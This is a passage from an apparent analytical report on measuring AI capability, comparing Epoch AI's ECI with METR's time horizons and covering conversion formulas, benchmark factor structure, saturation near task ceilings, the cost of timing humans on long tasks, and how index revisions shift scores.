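The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of two at GPT-5's score of 150, and by a factor of 18 at GPT-6 Astra's November 2026 score of 169. The middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 45 hours, happens to be close to the reported work week, but the 2025 data could not have ruled out 11 hours or 190.

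The longest forecast by Ho and colleagues has the same problem. They predict an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and translate it into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, neither of which matches 17. They also describe the forecast as a rise of 1.65 units. Added to GPT-5's 2.65, that gives 4.3 rather than 4.4, and this difference of 0.1 is enough to change the horizon by 45%.

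Their interval also appears too narrow. Its upper end is 11.5 times its lower end. Three years of growth at 0.67 units a year rather than 0.45 makes the predicted horizon 11.4 times longer, so uncertainty about the growth rate accounts for the whole interval, and uncertainty about the slope of 3.69 seems to be left out. If that slope were 10% too high or too low, and the line still passed through GPT-5's predicted horizon, the 2028 figure would change by a further factor of 1.9 in either direction. Ho and colleagues call this interpretation of ability scores "fairly speculative".

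Even with the correct slope, a time-horizon forecast will be wrong if it misjudges how fast ability grows. A forecaster who in April 2024 had extended the earlier pace of 0.35 units a year would have been 0.34 units too low after 12 months. That error is smaller than the gap between o1 and GPT-5 on the ability scale, but it would have made the forecast time horizon too short by a factor of 3.5.

Both inputs to a conversion also change after publication. Epoch AI raised Astra's score from 166 to 169 between September and November 2026, and the move to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. At five points per doubling, the older figures give Astra a horizon of 21 hours and the newer ones give 50, though neither model had changed. A conversion should be refitted when either scale is revised, but METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models measured on the first suite,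 which leaves fewer points for the new fit.

For most of 2026, METR's measurements were too imprecise to show which slope was right. Ten points above GPT-5, slopes of five and seven points per doubling give horizons that differ by a factor of 1.5. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is eight times as wide as that. According to METR, leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public also cut the model's central estimate by 40%. TH2 can now measure longer horizons, but errors in its estimated task lengths would carry over into any test of the conversion.

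The line relating ECI to time horizon may bend. Many of the models behind the published formula had horizons in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, so the formula may predict horizons that are too long for stronger models. The strongest models of 2025 show little sign of this. The ECI rose by under eight points from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 while the horizon grew sevenfold, which is less than three points per doubling of the horizon. But Opus 4.5's horizon is so uncertain that this is only weak evidence of a bend in the other direction.

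Many forecasters expect doublings to become easier. Todd explains that they think an AI that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should be able to do tasks of several months too. If so, horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially and the formula would underestimate them. A reader of the post disagreed because a junior developer who can deliver a feature over several weeks can't necessarily plan and guide a project of a million lines of code. Another common argument is that an AI able to do tasks no human can do would have an infinite horizon. If that argument is right, the formula must fail at some point, because it can't produce an infinite horizon from a finite score, but the same reader noted that we can't tell from the argument when this would happen.

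A converted horizon also applies only to the kind of task on which horizons were measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons on software tasks whose results are easy to check are around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and considers a factor of well over 100 plausible. The author had expected a factor of only about four. At five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, a factor of 20 corresponds to about 22 points, which is more than the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

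## Whether one number can describe a model's ability

Two models with the same ECI can have different time horizons if one is better at programming and the other at mathematics, because METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks.

The statistical model behind the ECI gives each AI model a single ability and assumes that scores on every benchmark rise with it. If model A has a higher ability than model B, A should do at least as well as B on every benchmark. When two models rank in a different order on different benchmarks, the fit treats the reversal as noise. If models have several separate abilities, the reversal may reflect a real difference between them, and an index and a time horizon can diverge for as long as companies train for one kind of work more than another.

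A time horizon also combines several skills into a single number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two hours on METR's task suite, but METR estimates that its horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

### One dominant factor

Epoch AI checked how closely 17 benchmarks (15 according to its method note) agree on which models are better. For each pair of benchmarks, it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs was 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different categories had a median of 0.68. The second figure would be far lower if mathematics and coding were unrelated abilities.

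Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, and a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of the same company's leaderboard. The largest component accounted for 79% of the variance and was the only one larger than random data would produce.

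One number may be enough to describe a model's ability because language models all start by learning to predict internet text. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this shared training may outweigh whatever else determines their scores.

Some other researchers have found three factors, and some have found eight. Zhu thinks the count depends as much on the rule for deciding which factors to keep as on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the count partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can't detect an ability that no test in the set measures.

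### How a wide range of models exaggerates agreement

Models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that this raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period, including METR's time horizons, even where those benchmarks rank current models differently.

Two tests correlate more strongly when the models being compared differ more in general ability. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus an independent strength on that test, and that these test-specific strengths have a standard deviation of 4 points. Among models from many years, general ability might have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the correlation between the tests would be 12² / (12² + 4²), or 0.90. Among the leading models of a single season, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points.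 The correlation would then fall to 3² / (3² + 4²), or 0.36, even though the tests and the spread of test-specific strengths are the same.

Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score the part that release date predicts. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so one factor still dominated. The size of the drop is very uncertain because the sample is small, and the 95% interval includes no drop. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are better for reasons other than the date.

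Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor among open models appeared to be largely a proxy for parameter count. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between the tests Kearns used from 0.64 to 0.48.

The long-range correlation between ECI and time horizon is relevant for forecasting where the frontier will be in two years, but the weaker agreement among models released in the same season matters more when estimating one new model's horizon from its ECI.

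### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for variation in the ECI's data that general ability doesn't explain. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then the weighted sum uncorrelated with the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

The first component captured about half the variance, and its main weights were all positive and of similar size. It therefore resembles general ability. The second component was only borderline significant. These are its largest weights:

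| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates desktop software | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates desktop software | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
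| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is good at acting as an agent but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which gave the component its name. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 scoring lowest.

This pattern could help explain why converted ability scores underestimated Claude models' time horizons, since METR's tasks also require a model to act as an agent.

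The second component is fragile, however. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the scores of the five most similar models. Models from one company often resemble each other, so this step could have strengthened a company-specific pattern.

The original stitching study supports the same pattern without filling any gaps in the data. Ho and colleagues compared each model's scores with those predicted from a single estimate of its ability. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text with images.

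Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

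A stronger test would be a benchmark of an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still tracked general ability, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

If the deep explanation is right, the relationship between the ECI and the time horizon should last, apart from any bends in the scales. If the contingent explanation is right, the relationship depends on how companies divide their effort, and a formula fitted in 2025 to convert one measure into the other could fail if their priorities change.

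### Separate scores for software and mathematics

Epoch AI now also publishes ability scores for single fields, using a method described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. The method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general index, then re-estimates every model's ability by least squares using only the benchmarks from one field.

Suppose there are only two benchmarks, one for software and one for mathematics, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model scores 73% on the first and 50% on the second. The software score puts it one logistic unit above the difficulty, which is 10 points at this slope, so its software ECI is 160. Its mathematics ECI is 150. A fit to both scores gives a general ECI of just under 155.

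A model needs informative scores, which Epoch AI now defines as scores between 5% and 95%, on at least two benchmarks in a field. The 90% intervals account for uncertainty in the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, and for chance in which benchmarks a model took. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so for the cybersecurity version Epoch AI first adds 34 of them and refits the whole statistical model.

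Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found the pattern in its title across most generations of Claude. But Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics ECIs within one point of their general scores, a smaller gap than in earlier models. The relative strengths of a company's models can therefore change within a few releases.

The field scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at software than at mathematics, because Epoch AI rescales them so that each of the general index's two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, gets the same score in every field. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the most "Claude-y" models and GPT-5 is the least, so the rescaling also hides both anchors' specialisation and stretches or shifts other models' scores.

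### A general factor with specific strengths

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested several possible structures directly. They used the individual answers of more than 4,000 open models to questions from six benchmarks, and compared six statistical models of how the answers might be related. They preferred a bifactor model, in which each question depends on a general ability and on one strength specific to its benchmark:

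P = σ(a₀g + a₁s − b)

Here g is the model's general ability, s is its specific strength on that benchmark, a₀ and a₁ are slopes, and b is the question's difficulty. If the slopes are equal, a model with g = 1 and s = 0 does as well on the benchmark as one with g = 0 and s = 1. Only the first should also do well on other benchmarks, but the two can't be told apart from their scores on this one alone.

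Hardy and colleagues measured how often each statistical model gave a higher probability to a correct held-out answer than to an incorrect one. The model with general ability alone did so 90% of the time, and the bifactor model, which adds specific strengths, did so 95% of the time. One number therefore accounted for most of the predictive accuracy, but including specific strengths improved predictions on held-out answers.

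General ability rose reliably with model size, while specific strengths often depended on training. Models tuned to follow instructions were much stronger on the instruction-following benchmark but weaker on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Different people trained these models in different ways, so the tuning may not have caused these differences.

When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by general ability, after adjusting for who had submitted them and how they were tuned, the results differed most from the leaderboard at the top. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%. A single score was therefore a good way to identify strong models, but not the strongest among them. This may not hold for frontier models, because many of the models studied were variants of a few open ones. Even the bifactor model left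 some links between questions unexplained.

### Placing people on the scale

A single scale describes people even less well than it describes AI models. An average person solves nearly all of ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles but does little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions. Many AI models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A single ability score cannot place the person above the model on one test and below it on the other.

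An extension of the ECI from September 2026 deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. The expected score on a benchmark is

c + (1 − c) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

where c is the score from guessing, d is the difficulty, and each λ is the weight that the benchmark gives to one ability. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The developers entered nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the AI models, from average humans to committees of experts.

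| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering tests | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown, because nobody ran these tests on them |

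The result for science reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. On a multiple-choice chemistry test, for example, experts in the field scored 43% and the best AI model scored 81%.

The four abilities also depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six per test-taker, which is very little data for estimating four abilities. Without more constraints, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The developers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and favored fits in which each new AI model was better than its predecessor. All ten runs then agreed on what the four abilities were, but four runs placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, the best AI models still had lower fluid intelligence than average people.

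The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-ability version did. But the comparison included people and the tests that people find easy, so a single scale was bound to fail. The result doesn't show how much four abilities would improve predictions for AI models alone.

### Whether a software index would predict horizons better

An index of software benchmarks should predict METR's time horizons better than a general index, because its tasks are more like METR's. No published study appears to have tested this with Epoch AI's software ECI, and the closest evidence is mixed.

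SWE-bench Verified alone predicted horizons worse than guessing the average did, as the last section described, and so did LiveBench. An index of several benchmarks might do better, because a single benchmark is noisy. In February 2026, a forecaster refitted the ECI to ten agentic or difficult reasoning benchmarks and used it to predict horizons based on eight earlier models. The predictions put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, but adding one more model's results to the fit put GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead. The forecaster didn't compare this narrower index with the general ECI.

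Zhu ran a similar test on benchmark scores, hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others, using either their average or three factors. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, including Terminal-Bench, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees, the average did better. If time horizons behave like these benchmarks, using several factors instead of an average would predict them slightly better.

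Much of the difference between general ability and time horizons may come from differences between companies. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted a line to Claude models alone, using Anthropic's own version of the general index, and got an R² above 0.99 for 50% horizons. Claude models have similar strengths, so a general score may be enough to distinguish them. But almost any measure of progress would fit well for a few models that improve steadily over time. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that the first check of the line was inconclusive because METR had tested an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview than the one used for the prediction.

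A fair comparison of the software and general ECIs would use the same models for both, at the same effort settings and on one version of METR's suite. It would predict each company's horizons from a line fitted to the other companies' models, so that near-identical versions of Claude don't help predict one another. It should include release date as a third predictor, to show how much either index adds to what the date alone predicts. It should measure errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which Epoch AI's rescaling of the software ECI doesn't affect.

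A software index may not be able to predict time horizons much better than the general ECI does. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is a factor of about 1.4, so even an index that captured software ability perfectly would typically miss the measured horizon by that much. The general ECI typically misses by a factor of 1.5. The smallest achievable error is somewhat lower than 1.4, because some of METR's errors affect all models alike and a fitted line absorbs them. But with only the 16 models from 2025 to compare, a small advantage for the software index would be hard to distinguish from chance.

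## How each measure holds up when models pass most of its tasks

METR's error bars grew well beyond a factor of two in 2026, when new models began to pass most of the tasks in its suite. The ECI has the same weakness, because it can separate models only on tests they sometimes fail.

When models pass most of the tasks in an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch together. The journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much higher without cheating. A weighted average of saturated tests flattens too. A time horizon can keep rising, but its confidence interval widens until the estimate is of little use.

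### Why precision falls near the ceiling

A pass or a failure is most informative when the result was hard to predict. Statisticians express this as Fisher information. On the two-parameter curve, a small rise in ability increases the chance of success p at a rate of αp(1 − p). The variance of a single result, which reflects how much luck affects it, is p(1 − p). Information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

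[αp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = α²p(1 − p)

Information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a slope of 1, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of success | Information per task | Share of the maximum | Tasks needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 100% | 100 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 64% | 160 |
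| 90% | 0.090 | 36% | 280 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 12% | 860 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4% | 2,500 |

A task that a model passes 97% of the time adds about one-ninth as much information as one it passes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 passes about 97% of one-minute tasks, so nine of them add about as much information as one one-hour task. The relationship is symmetrical, so tasks that the model passes only 3% of the time add equally little.

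Running the model more often doesn't make up for a shortage of suitable tasks. METR runs each task six times, but a model tends to pass or fail the same task consistently, so the later runs add little information. Related tasks also overlap, and Nguyen and Fithian count only 79 families among the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

The horizon also depends on the slope, which METR estimates separately for each model. If most tasks are shorter than the horizon, METR has to extend the curve past them to find where success falls to 50%. Suppose a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks and has attempted few longer ones. Its horizon would be 13 hours with a slope of 0.8, 20 hours with a slope of 0.6, and 44 hours with a slope of 0.4. Both drops in slope are 0.2, but the second adds more than three times as many hours as the first. This helps explain why the intervals of strong models extend much further above the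 estimate than below it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the TH1.1 chart

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published on 29 January, more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which tightened the upper ends of the intervals. When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 three weeks later, its estimate of about 12 hours still had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The top of that interval is 5.5 times the central estimate, and the central estimate is 2.3 times the bottom. GPT-5.2, the previous leader, had a horizon about half as long as Opus 4.6's, so that estimate lies inside the interval. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein, a member of METR's staff, also urged caution, writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

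METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the time horizon estimate from about 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to 8 or 20.

Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. It failed the other five every time, and those failures do the most to limit how long its time horizon could be. The human times for many of the long tasks are also guesses, so a wrong guess about one or two of the five would matter to the horizon estimate.

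A nearly saturated suite can still support a lower bound on a model's ability. Given the 14 solved tasks, Cotra found it implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks ten months later. But the suite can no longer support an upper bound, which developers need to show that a model can't yet do something dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how Anthropic relied instead on the opinion of researchers, who said Claude couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Such opinions can provide an upper bound when tests can't, but they are harder for outsiders to check.

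METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its chart in April. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks in the suite take people around 30 hours, about twice that threshold.

Nguyen and Fithian say the chart ends there. TH2 came out on 20 November, more than six months later. If horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, they more than tripled in that time. METR publishes an estimate for a public model once it has one it "can stand behind", but it also attributes gaps in its coverage to limited capacity. Over the same period, Epoch AI published ECI scores for several new frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

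### Longer tasks in TH2

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build new, longer ones as models improved.

TH2 has longer tasks, so the suite can again measure the horizons of frontier models. Faisal relays a work-week horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra, well above the 16 hours at which TH1.1 became unreliable. Horizons that long can be measured only if the suite contains tasks of a week or more that the models often fail.

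The added tasks bring a different kind of error because, according to Newsroom America, their lengths are estimates. METR may now be able to show clearly that a model passes half of a group of tasks, yet be unsure whether those tasks take people 20 hours or 80. Averaging over many tasks reduces independent errors, but it doesn't correct a tendency to guess too high or too low. If METR's experts overestimated every long task by a factor of two, the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, equivalent to 3.6 months of progress.

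Changing the tasks also makes older forecasts hard to check. In March, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on the kind of software task in METR's suite, if anyone could measure it. The reported horizon of a work week is well short of that. But TH2 includes more open-ended work than the earlier suites, so the guess may still have been right for the tasks Cotra had in mind.

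Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged in the title of their November report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". TH2 could saturate quickly. Lee thought adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, and longer ones after that, would keep METR's suite useful for at least a couple more years. This looks optimistic at the recent pace. If a suite is reliable up to about half the length of its longest tasks, as TH1.1 was, one with tasks of up to 160 hours would be reliable up to about 85 hours. At that pace, frontier models with a time horizon of 40 hours would reach that limit in four months.

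### The price of a human time

METR could replace its estimates with measurements by paying people to do the tasks, but the cost rises in proportion to task length. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that the horizon will be 40 hours in November 2026 and will keep doubling every 3.6 months.

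| Task length | Minimum cost of four attempts | Working time per attempt | When the frontier horizon reaches this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,600 | 1 day | Already passed |
| 40 hours | $8,000 | 1 week | November 2026 |
| 160 hours | $32,000 | 4 weeks | Mid-2027 |
| 640 hours | $128,000 | 16 weeks | Early 2028 |

Many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA had cost about $100,000 to create, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. That sum would pay for four attempts at each of only three 160-hour tasks, not counting the cost of designing them. Failed attempts raise the cost, because they cost as much as successful ones and METR doesn't use their times.

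METR would need tasks ten times as long each year to keep up with a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, and timing a person on each one would cost ten times as much. A large AI company could afford this for a while. Calendar time is a harder problem to solve, because the horizon would double more than once while one person worked through a 640-hour task.

Recruiting experienced programmers for tasks that take several weeks may be harder than paying them. Lee expects METR to struggle to find them, because many would have to leave their jobs.

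METR could avoid some of the cost by inferring human times from AI results, as Liu and colleagues did with BRIDGE. But to extend their fitted line to much longer tasks, METR would have to assume the relationship between length and difficulty that it needs to test.

### Whether very long tasks exist

Cotra doubts that the idea of a time horizon still works once tasks take several weeks, because longer tasks are easier to divide among people. People can't usefully share a typical one-hour task, such as finding out why a program fails a test, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide. A month of software work often goes faster when several people take separate parts, and projects that would take one person years nearly always have milestones and a team.

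On this view, many month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks. METR's rules exclude such collections, so fewer real projects will qualify as the required task length grows. Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year of work on a hard conjecture might count as a single long task.

If every long project could be split cleanly, an agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning and assigning the work and others doing it. Its measured horizon would then understate what a group of agents could do. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needed that understanding might itself take two months.

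One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring tasks instead by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that divides easily would then count as short, however many hours of work it contained. This might be a better guide to difficulty, but measuring it would mean hiring teams instead of individuals, and the results would not be comparable with earlier horizons.

### The ECI near the top of its benchmarks

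Epoch AI points out that the ECI, like an Elo rating, has no maximum. Its precision still depends on having benchmarks where the leading models don't all score close to 100%.

Epoch AI's published curves for ARC-AGI and WeirdML show that these tests now do little to separate the leading models. The table applies the curves to the November scores of GPT-6 Astra (169) and Claude Fable 5.2 (174), and adds an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 170.

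| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 169 | Expected score at ECI 174 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.5 points |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 87% | 91% | 4 points |
| Invented hard benchmark | 0.10 | 48% | 60% | 12 points |

On ARC-AGI, a difference of five ECI points would change the score by only half a percentage point. Mistakes in the answer key can easily hide a difference that small. They also cap the score, as Ho and colleagues note. On a test with a slope of 1 and errors in 6.5% of its questions, a model that answers every question correctly would appear to be 2.7 units above the test's difficulty, and so would any more capable model.

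The slope, α, also determines how long a benchmark stays useful. A model needs to gain 4.4/α ECI points to raise its score from 10% to 90%, which is 21 points on ARC-AGI and 55 on WeirdML. At 15.5 points a year, frontier models would take about 16 months to do this on ARC-AGI and three and a half years on WeirdML. Some benchmarks, such as the hardest tier of FrontierMath, stay useful for less time than either.

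Epoch AI publishes a model's score in a single field, such as mathematics, only if the model has two results between 5% and 95%. Results outside that range are the least informative, since even at either limit a task gives only 19% as much information as it would at 50%. Astra's 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, for example, would not count towards the two. The rule keeps Epoch AI from publishing very noisy scores, but a model could become too strong to get a mathematics score.

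The ECI still separated some of the leading models in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra had a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which corresponds to a lead of about 2.3 standard errors if the uncertainty follows a bell curve. Its probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 was 72%, a lead of only 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings of the time horizon, or roughly 18 ECI points at five points per doubling. A 90% interval would span about 15 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just under six points wide, so the ECI was perhaps two and a half times as precise. But Sonnet 4.5 was easier to measure because it was a few points behind the frontier.

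### When a new benchmark is too hard

Adding a difficult benchmark doesn't immediately help the index separate the strongest models, because scores near zero contain as little information as scores near 100%.

Suppose the best model has an ECI of 150 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. That score implies a difficulty of 169 if the slope is 0.2 and 189 if it is 0.1, and the data give little reason to prefer either. If a model with an ECI of 160 then scores 10%, the two scores together fit a slope of 0.17 and a difficulty of 173.

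When models score near zero on a test, their scores rule out the test being easy but put almost no upper limit on its difficulty. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. METR's suite had a similar problem at high scores, because Opus 4.6 passed so many tasks that the results barely limited how long its time horizon could be.

Testing more models helps to estimate a benchmark's difficulty only if their abilities differ and some of them score well above zero. If ten models all score 2%, the benchmark is hard, but the scores don't show how hard. A new benchmark therefore becomes useful for measuring frontier models some time after its release, and stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI needs several benchmarks at different stages.

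### Whether the ECI is "saturation-proof"

The ECI can saturate even though its scale has no upper limit. The lack of a limit is an advantage over a weighted average of percentages, which can't exceed 100%, but not over the time horizon, which can also rise indefinitely. METR's chart became unreliable at 16 hours because the suite had too few harder tasks, and an ECI built only from saturated benchmarks would become unreliable for the same reason. Its values could still rise, but they would depend on a few missed questions and on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores.

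The ECI's main advantage is that it is much easier to extend. Epoch AI can add almost any benchmark scored between 0 and 1, as long as enough models have taken it, whereas METR has to design tasks and measure how long people take to complete them. METR has released its suites about ten months apart. At the latest doubling time, horizons grow sevenfold in ten months, so each suite needs tasks several times as long as the last to keep pace.

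Epoch AI can also use problems that no person has solved, such as those in its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collection. METR could not time anyone solving such a problem, so it would have to guess how long a person would need. An index needs only a way to check the answers and a few models that solve some of the problems but not others.

Epoch AI's method is cheap partly because other people pay for the benchmarks. Someone still has to write hard questions and verify the answers, and both become more difficult as models overtake the experts who do this work. Epoch AI also has less control over what it measures than METR does. If the only unsaturated benchmarks left were in mathematics and programming, they would determine how the index ranked the leading models, whatever other benchmarks it included.

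A sudden acceleration would be the hardest test for the ECI. When Ho and colleagues simulated one, they assumed that the difficulty of new benchmarks would keep rising at a steady rate. Under that assumption they could detect the change early, but over a longer period the models would become too capable for the benchmarks to measure well. If the frontier sped up from 15.5 to 31 points a year while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old pace, frontier models would go from scoring 50% on the newest benchmarks to scoring 96% on the newest ones a year later, assuming a slope of 0.2.

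## How each measure changes when its tasks or method are revised

Harder tests keep a measure useful as AI improves, but adding them can change the scores of models that are already out. Revisions to the two indices raised GPT-6 Astra's ECI score by three points between September and November 2026 and lowered its Intelligence Index score by about four points between September and October.

### What the ECI's anchor models hold fixed

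Epoch AI estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. If a model does surprisingly badly on a benchmark, the fit can lower the model's estimated ability or raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty. Raising the difficulty also raises the estimated abilities of the other models tested on that benchmark, because the same score on a harder benchmark indicates greater ability. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly "even for models whose data have not changed".

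Two anchor models stop the whole scale from drifting. In the current method, Epoch AI first estimates raw abilities on a scale whose zero is the average difficulty of the benchmarks. Adding a hard benchmark raises that average and so lowers every raw ability. With 41 benchmarks, a 42nd that was 4.2 units harder than average would lower them all by 0.1. Epoch AI removes such shifts by converting each raw ability C into an ECI score:

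ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

C_Sonnet and C_GPT-5 are the raw abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which therefore always score 130 and 150.

The anchors set only the zero and the unit of the scale. Their own scores are fixed, so new evidence about an anchor changes the other models' scores. Suppose the raw abilities are 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2 for GPT-5 and 4 for a newer model, which gives the newer model an ECI of 170. If new results lower GPT-5's raw ability to 1.9, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the newer model rises to 172. A model halfway between the anchors would rise by only half a point. Frontier models are now far above both anchors, so errors in the anchors affect them most. In this example, the measured pace of progress also rises by 5%, without any new evidence about the newer models.

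Epoch AI says it may revisit the two calibration points. Changing them would change every model's score, even if the relative sizes of the gaps between models stayed the same.

Model rankings change little in a refit. When Epoch AI's researchers added older data, the largest shift was from 97th place to 102nd. Gaps between scores were slightly less stable in the original stitching study. Including older models raised GPT-4's score from 1.60 to 1.62 and lowered GPT-5's from 2.65 to 2.61, which shrank the gap between them by about 6%.

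The switch to a Bayesian fit in November 2026 reduced the influence of erratic benchmarks. The entry rule, which had accepted any four results, became stricter at the same time. Scores of models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about one point on average, though individual scores may have changed more. Astra's score rose three points over two months that included the switch, but new benchmark results were also added in that period, so the two published scores aren't enough to tell how much of the rise came from the new method.

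The pool had grown by only three benchmarks by mid-2026. This is a much smaller change than the random deletions Ho and colleagues tried, which changed the estimated pace of progress by up to about a fifth.

### Splitting a benchmark in two

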